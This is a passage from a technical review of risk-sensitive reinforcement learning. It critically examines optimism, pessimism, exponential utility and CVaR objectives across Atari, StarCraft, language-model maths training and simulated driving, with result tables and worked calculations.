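Cho and colleagues compared PQR with published scores on 55 Atari games after 50 million frames. The baselines include the implicit quantile network described earlier and Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The comparison used two protocols, the first of which starts each game with a random number of idle steps. In the second, known as sticky actions, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising a sequence of actions.

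| Measure | Quantile agent | Implicit quantile network | Rainbow | PQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle starts, mean | 559% | 902% | 1,160% | 1,121% |
| Idle starts, median | 118% | 131% | 154% | 124% |
| Sticky actions, mean | 562% | 940% | 965% | 962% |
| Sticky actions, median | 93% | 124% | 123% | 123% |

With idle starts, PQR's mean is 562 percentage points above the quantile agent's, but two games account for the whole difference. In *Video Pinball*, the human score is only 1,411 points above random play, so every 1,411 points add 100 per cent to an agent's result. PQR scored about 466,000 and the quantile agent about 104,000, and this gap alone adds 465 percentage points to PQR's lead in the mean over 55 games. *Berzerk* adds another 99. Over the remaining 53 games, PQR's mean was slightly lower than the quantile agent's.

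The *Berzerk* score may also depend on the protocol. PQR scored 137,873 with idle starts but only 2,707 with sticky actions, close to the human score of 2,630. Cho and colleagues warn that one game can dominate an average, and they trace 463 of the 483 percentage points in DLTV's published gain to *Venture*.

The number of games won is a steadier measure. With idle starts, PQR scored higher than the quantile agent in 37 games, lower in 16 and the same in two. (The paper reports 39 wins, which matches its scores only if ties count as wins.) With sticky actions, PQR scored higher in 42 of 55 games, and its median score was 30 points higher. The sticky-action result is the strongest evidence for PQR, because the wins are spread over many games and the protocol makes memorising a lucky sequence of actions less useful. PQR also roughly matched the implicit quantile network and Rainbow with sticky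 actions, although both had the advantage of learning from several steps of reward at a time.

PQR did not solve the games where rewards are hardest to find. It scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge* under both protocols, while the quantile agent averaged 301 with sticky actions. PQR's score would be expected if its critic was trained without any rewards, because every quantile would then be close to 0 and the weights would make little difference. In *Venture*, with idle starts, PQR's best score rose from 0 after 40 million frames to 993 after 50 million, while DLTV had reached 1,305 by 40 million.

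### Optimism first in teams of agents

In a team of learning agents, some of the variation in one agent's returns comes from its teammates' actions. This variation looks like chance to the agent, but it can shrink as the teammates learn. Optimism about it can therefore make sense for longer than optimism about a noisy slot machine.

*Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2023) uses a game in which predators earn 10 for catching a prey in pairs but lose 2 for catching one alone. We can simplify this to one decision, in which an agent either attacks or stays away for a reward of 0. If its partner attacks 10 per cent of the time, attacking has an average return of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so a risk-neutral agent stays away. A risk-neutral partner does the same, and the two never learn to cooperate. But the best quarter of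 the returns averages 2.8, so two agents that act on this quarter both attack and get 10. The partner must attack more than one time in six for attacking to be worthwhile on average, but only more than one time in 24 for it to be worthwhile when judged by the best quarter.

Oh, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried this kind of optimism in StarCraft battles, where each unit is an agent that sees only part of the field. They used DMIX, in which each agent learns quantiles for its own actions and a shared network combines them into a return distribution for the team. The network trains on the team's reward. Apart from occasional random picks, each agent takes the action with the highest

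average of the quantiles at levels between l and h

At the start, l is 0.75 and h is 1. Then l falls steadily to 0, at which point the agents are risk-neutral. In a cautious version, h then falls to 0.25, so the agents end up judging actions by the worst quarter of returns. The schedule lasts 10,000 to 50,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the 8 million training steps.

The table gives the final percentage of battles won, averaged over five runs. The map names mostly list the units on each side.

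| Map | Neutral throughout | Optimistic, then neutral | Cautious throughout | Optimistic, then cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 95.1 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 98.8 |
| 3s5z | 82.2 | 84.9 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| 5m vs 6m | 60.7 | 71.8 | 69.6 | 79.2 |
| 3s vs 5z | 42.2 | 60.4 | 0 | 0 |
| corridor | 53.3 | 66.2 | 12.2 | 32.0 |
| 6h vs 8z | 23.5 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| MMM2 | 4.4 | 51.8 | 0.2 | 60.7 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 | 8.6 |

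Starting optimistically helped the neutral agents on six of the eight maps, and the average gain across all eight was 12.7 percentage points. Much of this came from *MMM2*, but the average gain on the other seven maps was still 7.8 points. The effect is surprisingly large for such a short phase. One possible reason is that early data shape how the team coordinates, and later training builds on that. The researchers chose the schedule length from several values, and it differed between maps, so the comparison may somewhat favour the scheduled agents.

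Risk-seeking helped agents collect early experience, but agents that stayed risk-seeking failed on every map. On one map where Oh and colleagues recorded behaviour, risk-seeking agents moved around more and attacked less, while cautious ones concentrated on attacking. Longer schedules also reduced performance on the map where the researchers varied schedule length.

The 2023 work tested the idea in two simpler games. In a one-step game, the team gets its highest reward, 8, only if every agent picks the first action. To a single agent, that action looks much worse than the third, because its average reward is −56 compared with −26. Epsilon-greedy agents got a reward of 5. DLTV reached 8 about half the time, and agents acting on the best quarter of returns did better. In the predator game, both epsilon-greedy and DLTV performed poorly over six runs, and agents whose optimism faded on a schedule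 did much better. Oh and colleagues argue that giving every agent the same level of risk is important, because the agents are then likely to try the cooperative action at the same time.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this a firmer theoretical basis. It defines optimistic value functions that correspond to risk-seeking measures, derives a policy gradient for them and uses it to build actor-critic algorithms in which each agent learns separately. In its experiments, risk-seeking updates consistently improved coordination compared with risk-neutral updates and simpler optimistic rules. The paper leaves two practically important steps to future work: guaranteeing how much data the algorithms need, and combining them with widely used multi-agent methods such as QMIX, on which DMIX builds.

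### Optimism for exploring and pessimism for learning

With continuous actions, researchers often use pessimism for a different reason, which is to stop the critic from overestimating returns. Methods such as TD3 and SAC train two critics and use the lower of their estimates, which equals

average of the two estimates − half the difference between them

The penalty depends on how much the critics disagree, and disagreement usually reflects a lack of data more than randomness in the environment. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023) interprets these methods as maximising a risk-sensitive utility instead of the expected return.

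Suppose two critics both value one action at 5, but value another at 3 and 8. An agent that chooses by the lower estimate takes the first action and may never find out which estimate of the second was right. If it chooses by the higher estimate, it tries the second action and gets the data needed to find out. But if it also used the 8 in its training targets, any error in that estimate would spread to the values of earlier states.

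TOP (tactical optimism and pessimism), which Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a bandit algorithm to choose between optimism and pessimism. The algorithm picks a setting for each episode, observes the total reward and adjusts how often it picks each setting. Like QUOTA's option values, this signal measures how much reward a setting currently earns, not how much the agent learns from using it.

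The bandit also gets feedback slowly. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a million steps of training give it only 1,000 results, spread over all its settings. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that this limits TOP to a small number of settings. The paper's competing method adjusts pessimism after every update, using an estimate of the critic's current bias.

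The comparison used TOP's bandit inside the competing agent, so the two versions differed only in how they chose pessimism. On a simulated humanoid, the bandit soon settled on strong pessimism, because learning was unstable without any. A walking robot and a four-legged one needed moderate pessimism, which the bandit failed to find, and it did much worse there. The competing method also did better on three tasks in another simulator, especially a difficult running task. These tests come from TOP's competitors and don't use TOP's complete original agent, but they point to a plausible weakness in learning a level of risk from whole episodes.

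The Dual Actor-Critic, from *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, avoids having to choose a single level of risk by training two actors, each with its own level, on the same pair of critics. The optimistic actor explores, and the pessimistic actor supplies the next actions for the critics' training targets. In the example, the optimistic actor would try the second action while the training targets continued to assume the first. The optimistic actor's objective also limits how far it moves from the pessimistic actor, because the critics would otherwise have little data on what the pessimistic actor does.

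### Where the gains come from

For PQR and DMIX, added computation is the easiest explanation to rule out. PQR needs no extra network, and Cho and colleagues report that it lengthens training by at most 2 per cent. The schedule in DMIX only changes which quantiles the agents average. By contrast, QUOTA adds an output for the option values, and the Dual Actor-Critic trains a second actor.

Part of PQR's lead over QUOTA probably comes from differences in implementation rather than from how it handles risk. Cho and colleagues list two sets of scores for the same quantile agent on 49 games. Its median score is 121 per cent in a public collection of reference agents but 78 per cent in the QUOTA experiments, a gap much larger than PQR's six-point advantage in the median with idle starts. PQR beat QUOTA in 42 of the 49 games, but the reference quantile agent also beat the QUOTA experiments' version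 of it in 34.

The comparison also mixes training lengths and scoring rules. Cho and colleagues state that all the agents were trained for 40 million frames, but Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for 40 million steps of four frames each. Zhang and colleagues also reported the average of the last 1,000 episodes, while the PQR figures are best scores. On the same list, QUOTA has a lower mean than its baseline, 384 against 463 per cent, although its median is higher. Without *Video Pinball*, QUOTA's mean would be higher than the baseline's. The same game accounts for most of PQR's gain.

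Most of these researchers think that acting at several levels of risk helps by improving coverage, meaning that the agent tries more of the actions worth trying. QUOTA tests this fairly cleanly because its quantile updates are the same as the baseline's, so any gain must come from the data or from the option values' effect on the layers they share with the quantile estimates. The gain in final scores was modest. In the small chain, the randomised DLTV and PQR took the best action more often and estimated its returns better than DLTV did, which fits the coverage explanation well. For Atari, neither team reports how many different states its agents visited.

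Random weights could also reduce estimation bias. Suppose two actions each have a true value of 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.5, so a critic that always uses it in the target learns values that are too high. If random weights reverse the ranking in a quarter of the cases where the estimates differ, the average falls to 0.25. PQR's target never has a higher average than the ordinary target, so it can only reduce this kind of overestimation, but it risks making some targets too low.

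PQR uses the random weights both to act and to choose the next action in its targets, so its results can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of bias. Testing two more agents would separate them, one using the weights only to act and the other only in its targets. If the second agent improved as much as PQR, exploration would explain little of PQR's improvement.

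## Training on the best or the worst outcomes

Most of the methods in the previous section change which actions an agent tries, but still train it towards the highest average return. Policy-gradient methods can build an attitude to risk into the training objective itself. An ordinary policy gradient samples several attempts at a task and makes the actions in each attempt more or less likely in proportion to

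return of the attempt − average return

A risk-sensitive version replaces this score so that the best or the worst attempts count for more.

Markowitz and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, give a general form of such objectives. They maximise the average of

utility of the return × weight for its rank

where the rank is the share of attempts that do no better. With suitable utilities and weights, this covers CVaR and all the measures that Dabney and colleagues tested.

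The simplest weights use a cutoff. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes a risk-averse method from 2015 that minimises the risk in the worst returns, and a risk-seeking method from 2019 that updates the policy only on attempts above a chosen quantile. A cutoff can remove the incentive to improve. In a pass-or-fail task with success probability p, the average of the best tenth of returns is 10p until p reaches 10 per cent, and 1 after that. An agent trained on this average gains nothing by succeeding more than one time in ten. That may be enough for a search that keeps only its best result, but not for an agent that has to succeed every time.

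### How risk-seeking gives hard problems more weight

Exponential utility has no cutoff. If success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0, its value is

(1/beta) log(1 + p(e^beta − 1))

This rises with p for every beta, so the best policy for a single problem is the same as under the ordinary average. What changes is how steeply the value rises. The ordinary average is p itself, with a slope of 1, while the slope here is

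(e^beta − 1) / (beta (1 + p(e^beta − 1)))

Exponential utility multiplies the gradient by this factor. At a beta of 2, the factor is about 3.0 for a problem that the agent solves 1 per cent of the time, 0.76 at 50 per cent and 0.47 at 90 per cent. Problems with a success rate below 34 per cent gain weight at this beta, and the others lose it.

The ordinary gradient gives a successful attempt a score of 1 − p and a failed one a score of −p, where p is the probability of success. Exponential utility multiplies both scores by the same factor, so with exact gradients it changes the size of the policy update on any one problem but not its direction. This scaling matters when an agent learns many problems at once and improving on one can make it worse at another.

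Suppose one policy solves each of two problems half the time, and another solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The second policy has the higher average success rate, 55 per cent against 50. But with a beta of 2, the average exponential utility per problem is 0.72 for the first policy and 0.68 for the second. Seeking risk on each problem separately therefore favours policies that spread their success more evenly across problems.

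Even with the extra weight, the hardest problems have less influence on training than moderately hard ones. A problem's influence can be measured by the average size of its scores, which is proportional to p(1 − p) times the factor above. In ordinary training, a problem with a 50 per cent success rate has 25 times as much influence as one with a 1 per cent rate. At a beta of 2, it still has 6.4 times as much, and the problems with the most influence are those that the agent solves 27 per cent of the time.

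Risk-seeking training also doesn't help when none of the agent's attempts succeed. If an agent makes 16 attempts at a problem with a 1 per cent success rate, all 16 fail in 85 per cent of cases. Every score is then 0, whatever beta is.

### Escaping a second-best action

With more than two possible rewards, exponential utility can also change the direction of the update. Suppose three actions give fixed rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a softmax policy chooses them 1, 90 and 9 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.55, so the middle action is slightly better than average. Because the policy chooses it so often, the ordinary gradient raises its parameter ten times as fast as the best action's, which makes the best action less likely.

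The table shows the relative change in the best action's probability after the first update, divided by the learning rate, which is small.

| Beta | Relative change in the best action's probability |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | −0.032 |
| 2 | −0.012 |
| 4 | +0.003 |
| 12 | +0.083 |
| 100 | +0.018 |

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this pattern is general. If some action is neither the best nor the worst, then for some policies the ordinary gradient makes the best action less likely. A large enough beta always makes the best action more likely, but beyond some point a larger beta makes the improvement smaller.

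They also tested this on 100 actions with fixed rewards, starting with a policy concentrated on an action worth 0.6. The policy settled on that action when beta was below 4 and found the action worth 1 when beta was 4 or more. The ordinary policy might also have moved off the 0.6 action eventually, but perhaps too late to be useful.

Jiang and colleagues use this experiment to explain why ordinary training limits language models, which start with strong preferences for certain solutions. The analogy is weaker for mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, because there a higher beta changes the weight of each problem but not the direction of its update, as in the pass-or-fail calculation.

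### Results for language models

Jiang and colleagues added exponential utility to GRPO, a common method for training language models to reason. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The risk-seeking version changes only the score

(1/beta) × (exp(beta × reward) / group average of exp(beta × reward) − 1)

The researchers trained five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 32 attempts, averaged over the six sets. MATH, DeepMath and DAPO are sets of training problems.

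| Model and training set | GRPO, one attempt | Risk-seeking, one attempt | GRPO, 32 attempts | Risk-seeking, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

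In these comparisons, risk-seeking raised the success rate over 32 attempts by between 1.6 and 5 percentage points, and changed the rate for one attempt by between −0.1 and +2.6 points. Average performance on the test problems therefore fell very little, if at all. During training, the average reward grew more slowly at higher values of beta, even though the models solved more of the training problems at least once. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the slower growth may have prevented overfitting.

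The gains were less consistent on individual test sets. The smallest model's single-attempt score fell 2.1 points on MATH500, the largest set, which has 500 problems. The other five sets have only 30 or 40 problems each but count equally in the average, so a few problems can shift it noticeably. The main results also come without margins of error.

The trained models' advantage over the untrained ones depends on the number of attempts per problem. With more than 256 attempts, several models trained with ordinary GRPO did worse than their untrained versions. Risk-seeking training removed this disadvantage for three of the models, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still did no better than their untrained versions with many attempts. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policies were too far from where those two models started.

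Their detailed results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit the idea that hard problems gained weight. The model solved more problems than it did under GRPO but made a few more mistakes on easy ones. In the five smaller sets, 8 per cent of problems went from no success under GRPO to a success rate of up to 40 per cent, while 3 per cent went the other way. Another 3 per cent fell from perfect success to between 60 and 100 per cent, while 1 per cent rose from that range to perfect success.

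It also gave a larger number of distinct final answers, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign of more varied reasoning. This is weak evidence, because when a problem has one correct answer, more distinct answers mean more kinds of mistakes.

A more direct way to improve results over many attempts is to maximise the probability of at least one success in k attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The slope of this objective with respect to the success rate p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), where k is the number of attempts. With four attempts, the slope is 3.9 at a success rate of 1 per cent, similar to that of exponential utility with a beta of 2, but only 0.004 at 90 per cent. Once the model usually solves a problem, the objective barely rewards further gains in reliability.

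The results show the same trade-off. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DeepMath, two methods of this kind reached 51.0 and 49.8 per cent over 32 attempts, compared with 48.3 per cent for exponential utility. On one attempt they reached 26.2 and 26.3 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent for exponential utility. A third method did worse than GRPO on both measures when used to train the smallest model. The scores it gave to answers were never negative, so it never directly discouraged wrong answers, and its policy quickly lost variety.

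Jiang and colleagues recommend a beta of 2. They tried starting with a high beta and lowering it, switching to the ordinary average partway through, and using a higher beta for harder problems. None of these beat a constant beta of 2 on one attempt, so the benefit of brief early optimism in the StarCraft experiments doesn't automatically carry over to language models.

### Rewarding the best of several tries

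ReMax, the objective from Nishimori and colleagues, also rewards the best of several tries, but takes into account that the agent may not know what its actions are worth. For M tries, it maximises

the average over possible environments of [the expected highest action value among M sampled actions]

Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent believes with probability 0.75 that the first action gives the reward. With one try, it should always take the first action. With two tries, repeating an action adds nothing, so the agent maximises its expected best result by taking the first action 75 per cent of the time. This raises the expected best result from 0.75 to 0.81, but lowers the average reward of a single try from 0.75 to 0.625. With five tries, the agent would take the first action only about 57 per cent of the time.

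The objective compares average values within each possible environment, so random variation in an action's rewards doesn't make that action more attractive. In the earlier noise trap, an agent that knows the noisy action averages 0.4 always prefers the sure 0.5. An agent scored on its best reward from several tries would prefer the noisy action, which sometimes gives 0.8.

In most environments, the agent can't return to the same state to try another action. Nishimori and colleagues therefore let it compare the observed return with the critic's estimates for the other actions. Before it subtracts a baseline, each action's score is

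M × expected amount by which the return beats the best of M − 1 other sampled actions

where a return that doesn't beat them counts as zero. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, two tries give the best action a score of 0.9 and the middle one about 0.11. The best action's probability then rises on the first update instead of falling.

The formula also works when M isn't a whole number, which allows much milder settings. With M = 1.2, the best action in the example would still become less likely at first, but more slowly than under the ordinary gradient.

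Nishimori and colleagues built this into the policy-gradient method PPO and tested it on four simplified Atari games, with ten training runs each. Settings of 1.2 and 1.4 did better overall than PPO with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting less predictably. Higher and lower settings did worse. Agents took their most likely action during testing, so these scores don't reflect reward lost to random actions during training. The researchers tuned the number of tries for ReMax but used default settings for PPO, which may have favoured ReMax.

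The advantage was smaller in Craftax, a large survival game. The table shows the share of the maximum reward, averaged over five runs of a billion steps each.

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| PPO with an action-value critic, no bonus | 9.31% |
| The same with an entropy bonus | 11.85% |
| ReMax with 1.2 tries, no bonus | 11.87% |
| ReMax with 1.4 tries, no bonus | 10.79% |

ReMax did as well as an entropy bonus here, but not better. Its agents in both tests used a single critic and treated its changing estimates as a rough substitute for uncertainty about the environment. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the agents mainly acted more randomly, and that there was no clear evidence they planned exploration over many steps. In simple bandit problems, where the agent tracked its uncertainty explicitly, regret grew about as slowly as with two established exploration methods.

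### Seeking only the risk that the policy creates

A policy's returns can vary because the environment is random or because the policy itself chooses at random. Exponential utility normally responds to both. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Policy Gradients*, use a version that responds only to the policy's own randomness. They first imagine fixing everything random in the environment, then apply exponential utility to the policy's choices, and finally take an ordinary average over environments. For small beta, this is approximately

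average return + (beta/2) × average variance caused by the policy

The test used a five-by-five version of DeepSea in which always going left gives 0 and always going right gives a random return that averages 0. With a positive beta, the trained agent chose each route about half the time. This split maximises the variance that comes from the agent's own choices, whereas ordinary exponential utility would favour always taking the random route.

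With a negative beta, the agent mostly went left. Lorberbom and colleagues attribute this to the left route's lack of variance, but their objective assigns 0 to both always going left and always going right, because neither policy has any randomness of its own. The preference more likely arose during learning, because routes that go right only part of the way lose reward without reaching the end.

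The method can keep a policy from committing too early without attracting it to noisy rewards. Its main limitation is that training has to return to earlier states and try other actions under the same random conditions, which is possible in some simulators but not in the real world.

### When training on failures ignores success

Markowitz and colleagues found that giving moderate extra weight to episodes where the agent does badly improved exploration. One likely reason is that this weighting keeps training focused on situations the agent hasn't mastered. If the agent earns a return of 9 or 10 from easy starting positions and 1 or 2 from hard ones, the lowest-ranked episodes come from the hard positions, so an improvement from 1 to 2 gets more weight than one from 9 to 10.

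This is consistent with the language-model results, where seeking risk gave hard problems more weight. Both methods can shift attention towards difficult situations because they compare different sets of outcomes. Jiang and colleagues apply their objective to each problem separately, while Markowitz and colleagues rank all episodes together.

Within a single pass-or-fail task, pessimism has the opposite effect and weakens learning while success is rare. The table shows how much each objective multiplies the ordinary gradient at three success rates.

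| Objective | 1% success | 50% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential utility, beta = 2 | 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Best of four attempts | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Exponential utility, beta = −2 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.9 |
| Worse of two attempts | 0.02 | 1 | 1.8 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 0 | 0 | 5 |

CVaR is the extreme case. If an agent fails half the time, the worst fifth of its returns are all failures, so the objective doesn't change until the success rate passes 80 per cent.

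Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this blindness to success. A typical CVaR gradient multiplies the direction that would make each of the worst episodes more likely by

(return − cutoff) / fraction

where the cutoff is the highest return in the worst fraction. If all the episodes in that fraction have the same return, every return equals the cutoff, and the whole gradient is zero. The policy then stays as it was, so the next batch comes from the same distribution and will probably give a zero gradient too.

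Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and trains on only the worst ten of every 50 episodes. It gets a useful gradient only if fewer than ten episodes fail, which happens less than once in 300,000 batches. In every other batch, it discards all the successful episodes.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that training only on the worst episodes can stop a policy from improving when a large enough share of its returns have exactly the same low value. If the bad returns differ, the agent can still learn to avoid the worst of them, but it learns nothing from the most successful episodes.

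Their remedy, Cross-entropy Soft-Risk, has two parts. The first is to train on all episodes initially, then gradually narrow the selection to the intended worst fraction. In the example, an agent that fails half the time can learn from the worst 60 per cent of episodes, because that group includes some successes. As the selection narrows, the agent can keep learning only if its failure rate falls fast enough for the group to still include successes.

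The second part samples difficult training conditions more often, and corrects for this when weighting the episodes. While the selection is still broad, the agent can then learn from successful behaviour in difficult conditions instead of seeing mostly easy ones. Sampling this way requires some control over the training environment, such as the ability to choose the weather in a driving simulator.

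### Learning a cautious policy optimistically

Even with a useful gradient, a cautious agent may avoid an action before it has enough data to know whether the action is dangerous. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, keep CVaR as the objective but make the agent optimistic about return distributions it has little data on. Their update moves some probability from the lower end of an estimated distribution to its upper end, and the agent then computes CVaR from the altered distribution.

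Take the earlier risky action, which returns 10 nine times in ten and −40 otherwise, and the safe action that always returns 4. By the average of the worst fifth of returns, the risky action is worth −15. Moving a probability x from −40 to 10 raises its value to

−15 + 250x

so the agent prefers the risky action while x is above 0.076. If x is 1/√n after n tries, and the other estimates are accurate, the agent switches to the safe action after 173 tries. By then, it has had about 17 returns of −40.

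In a simulator, those 17 disasters may be an acceptable price for reliable estimates. In a real vehicle, they could be crashes.

Keramati and colleagues prove that their update converges and is optimistic when the agent evaluates a fixed policy and stores a separate distribution for each state and action. The guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data, so it doesn't show how many tries a particular task needs.

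### Keeping exponential objectives stable

Exponential utility avoids the hard cutoff of CVaR, but its values can become extremely large or small. With right-or-wrong rewards and a beta of 2, the exponential is at most 7.4. In a task where the return can reach 110, a beta of 1 gives an exponential of about 6 × 10⁴⁷, more than the usual 32-bit number format can store. At a beta of −1, the exponential is so small that the computer rounds it to zero in this format.

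Even when returns are moderate, a gradient estimate may depend almost entirely on one episode in the batch. At a beta of 2, an episode with a return of 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a return of 5.

An agent has to average the sampled exponentials before taking the logarithm, so it can't avoid this problem by taking the logarithm of each one first. That would undo the exponential and give back the ordinary return, and the agent would lose its sensitivity to risk.

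Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, store the logarithm of that average instead of the average itself. If the critic's logarithmic estimate is x and its training target is y, the gradient of the squared error between the exponentials contains the factor

e^x (e^x − e^y)

They rewrite this as

e^(x + max(x, y)) × f

where f always lies between −1 and 1. Only the first part can become extremely large or small, so they subtract a common constant from its exponent across the batch and clip what remains. Subtracting the constant keeps the relative weights of the samples, but clipping can change them. It may therefore reduce the influence of the extreme outcomes to which the objective is meant to be sensitive.

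Their policy update is also approximate. The exact gradient gives more weight to states that lead to good or bad outcomes, depending on the sign of beta. The practical algorithm instead uses states from stored experience and leaves out a term that is hard to estimate. Granados and Pacheco prove that a small enough step of this kind doesn't make the policy worse, but only for policies that store a separate action for each state.

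The critic's first test was CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The new critic produced an optimal policy for all four values of beta tested between −1 and 1, while directly learning the exponentials did so for only one. CartPole's rewards and movements are not random, so this tests numerical stability and not whether the agent handles risk well.

One experiment tested how beta affects an agent's attitude to risk in a ten-by-ten grid with a cliff. The penalty was 1 for each move and 10 for falling off the cliff, and the agent moved in a random direction a fifth of the time. Agents with a beta of −1 took a long route away from the cliff, and those with a beta of 1 took the shortest route beside it. These agents used a simple table of exponential values without the new stabilising method. At a beta of −10, the values became so extreme that the agent couldn't reach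 its goal.

Granados and Pacheco then tested the full actor-critic on three simulated robots that could move left or right, with zero-mean random rewards added on one side. Over ten runs per robot, their agent mostly avoided the noisy side and had a higher average return than an earlier actor-critic based on exponential utility. Its average return was similar to that of a strong method that penalises variation in rewards, and higher on the four-legged robot. In a preprint version, they also tested a simulated pendulum on a cart. The agent sought out noisy rewards at a beta of 1 and avoided them at −1, with high average returns in both cases.

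Being cautious loses little reward in these tasks, because the noise adds nothing to the average and the robots can earn reward by moving the other way. The tasks show that the agent can learn the intended preference, but not how much average return it would give up where the risky option has the higher average. Granados and Pacheco also warn that their method may not prevent instability in every task, and that beta still needs tuning for each one.

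## Choosing the level of risk to suit the situation

A level of risk that works well in one task may be too low or too high in another, and training a separate agent for each level takes time. Researchers can instead train one network that takes the risk level as an input alongside the state. The network learns both cautious and bold behaviour, and a user can switch between them without retraining.

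Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained an agent of this kind to drive. For each training episode, they drew a level at random between 0.01 and 1 and kept it fixed. The level was meant to be the fraction of returns, counted from the worst, whose average the agent maximises. At 1 the agent would be risk-neutral, and at 0.02 it would consider only the worst 2% of returns.

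### A normal distribution of returns

Their critic estimates only a mean m and a standard deviation s for each action, and treats the returns as normally distributed. It learns the mean in the usual way and the variance from

average of [(reward + gamma × next mean)² + gamma² × next variance] − m²

where the average covers the possible next states. For a normal distribution, the CVaR of the worst fraction q has an exact formula:

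m − s × φ(z)/q

Here z is the standard normal quantile at level q, and φ is the standard normal density. For the worst 2% of returns, this gives m − 2.42s. The actor, which picks the agent's actions, adjusts them to raise this value.

Tang and colleagues print a different formula, which uses the level itself as z. Taken literally, a level of 0.02 then means the average of the worst 51 per cent of returns, and a level of 1 means the average of the worst 84 per cent. If their code follows the printed formula, their agents differed much less in caution than the labels suggest.

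The normal distribution is also a poor match for rare crashes. The risky action from the first section, which returns 10 nine times in ten and −40 otherwise, has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15. The correct normal formula gives an average of −21 for the worst tenth of its returns, but the true figure is −40. The proof behind the actor's update has a bigger gap, because it assumes a deterministic policy and environment. Returns then don't vary, so the proof doesn't cover random traffic.

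### Fewer collisions, but few merges

The agent learned two manoeuvres in a simple simulator, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a merge onto a highway. It controlled only its acceleration. Other cars yielded to the agent, ignored it or sped up, and it couldn't tell in advance which. The reward was −50 for a collision, 0 for an unfinished manoeuvre, and a positive amount that shrank with time for a finished one.

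The table shows averages over six tests per manoeuvre, each with 100 trials and with faster or denser traffic than in training. DDPG is the ordinary actor-critic algorithm that the method builds on.

| Agent | Left turn, collisions | Left turn, completed | Merge, collisions | Merge, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Level 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.2% | 7% |
| Level 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0.3% | 50% |
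| Level 0.6 | 1.3% | 99% | 1.5% | 84% |
| Level 1 | 20% | 80% | 12% | 84% |
| DDPG | 14% | 86% | 3.7% | 96% |

Tang and colleagues write that their cautious policies kept a high success rate. That is true of the left turn, but in the merge the most cautious agent avoided collisions mainly by not merging.

The rewards help explain this. A merge that takes 100 steps scores about 15, and a car that never merges scores 0. With exact estimates, a risk-neutral agent should merge whenever the chance of a collision is below 23 per cent. An agent that maximises the average of the worst 2 per cent of its returns should merge only when that chance is below about 0.5 per cent. When Tang and colleagues tried a collision penalty of −1,000 instead, the agents were similarly timid and often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

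Level 1 is a misleading baseline. It should behave much like DDPG, but it crashed in 15 per cent of left turns even in the training traffic, where DDPG crashed in none. Part of the apparent benefit of caution therefore comes from the shared network performing badly at level 1, its least cautious setting. Compared with DDPG, level 0.6 cut merge collisions by more than half but completed 13 per cent fewer merges.

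The trained agents also drove in CARLA, a more detailed simulator, without further training. In the left turn, the collision rate rose from 0 at level 0.2 to 24 per cent at 0.5 and 42 per cent at 1. In the merge, agents at level 0.2 collided in 2 per cent of runs and completed 83 per cent, while those at level 0.5 collided in 4 per cent and completed 89 per cent. The best level depended on the manoeuvre, and Tang and colleagues left choosing it automatically to later work.

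### Adding caution only after training

Tang and colleagues argue against the simpler method of training a risk-neutral agent and applying a risk measure to its return distributions when it drives. They say this would fail because those distributions are calculated as if the agent will go back to its risk-neutral policy at the next step.

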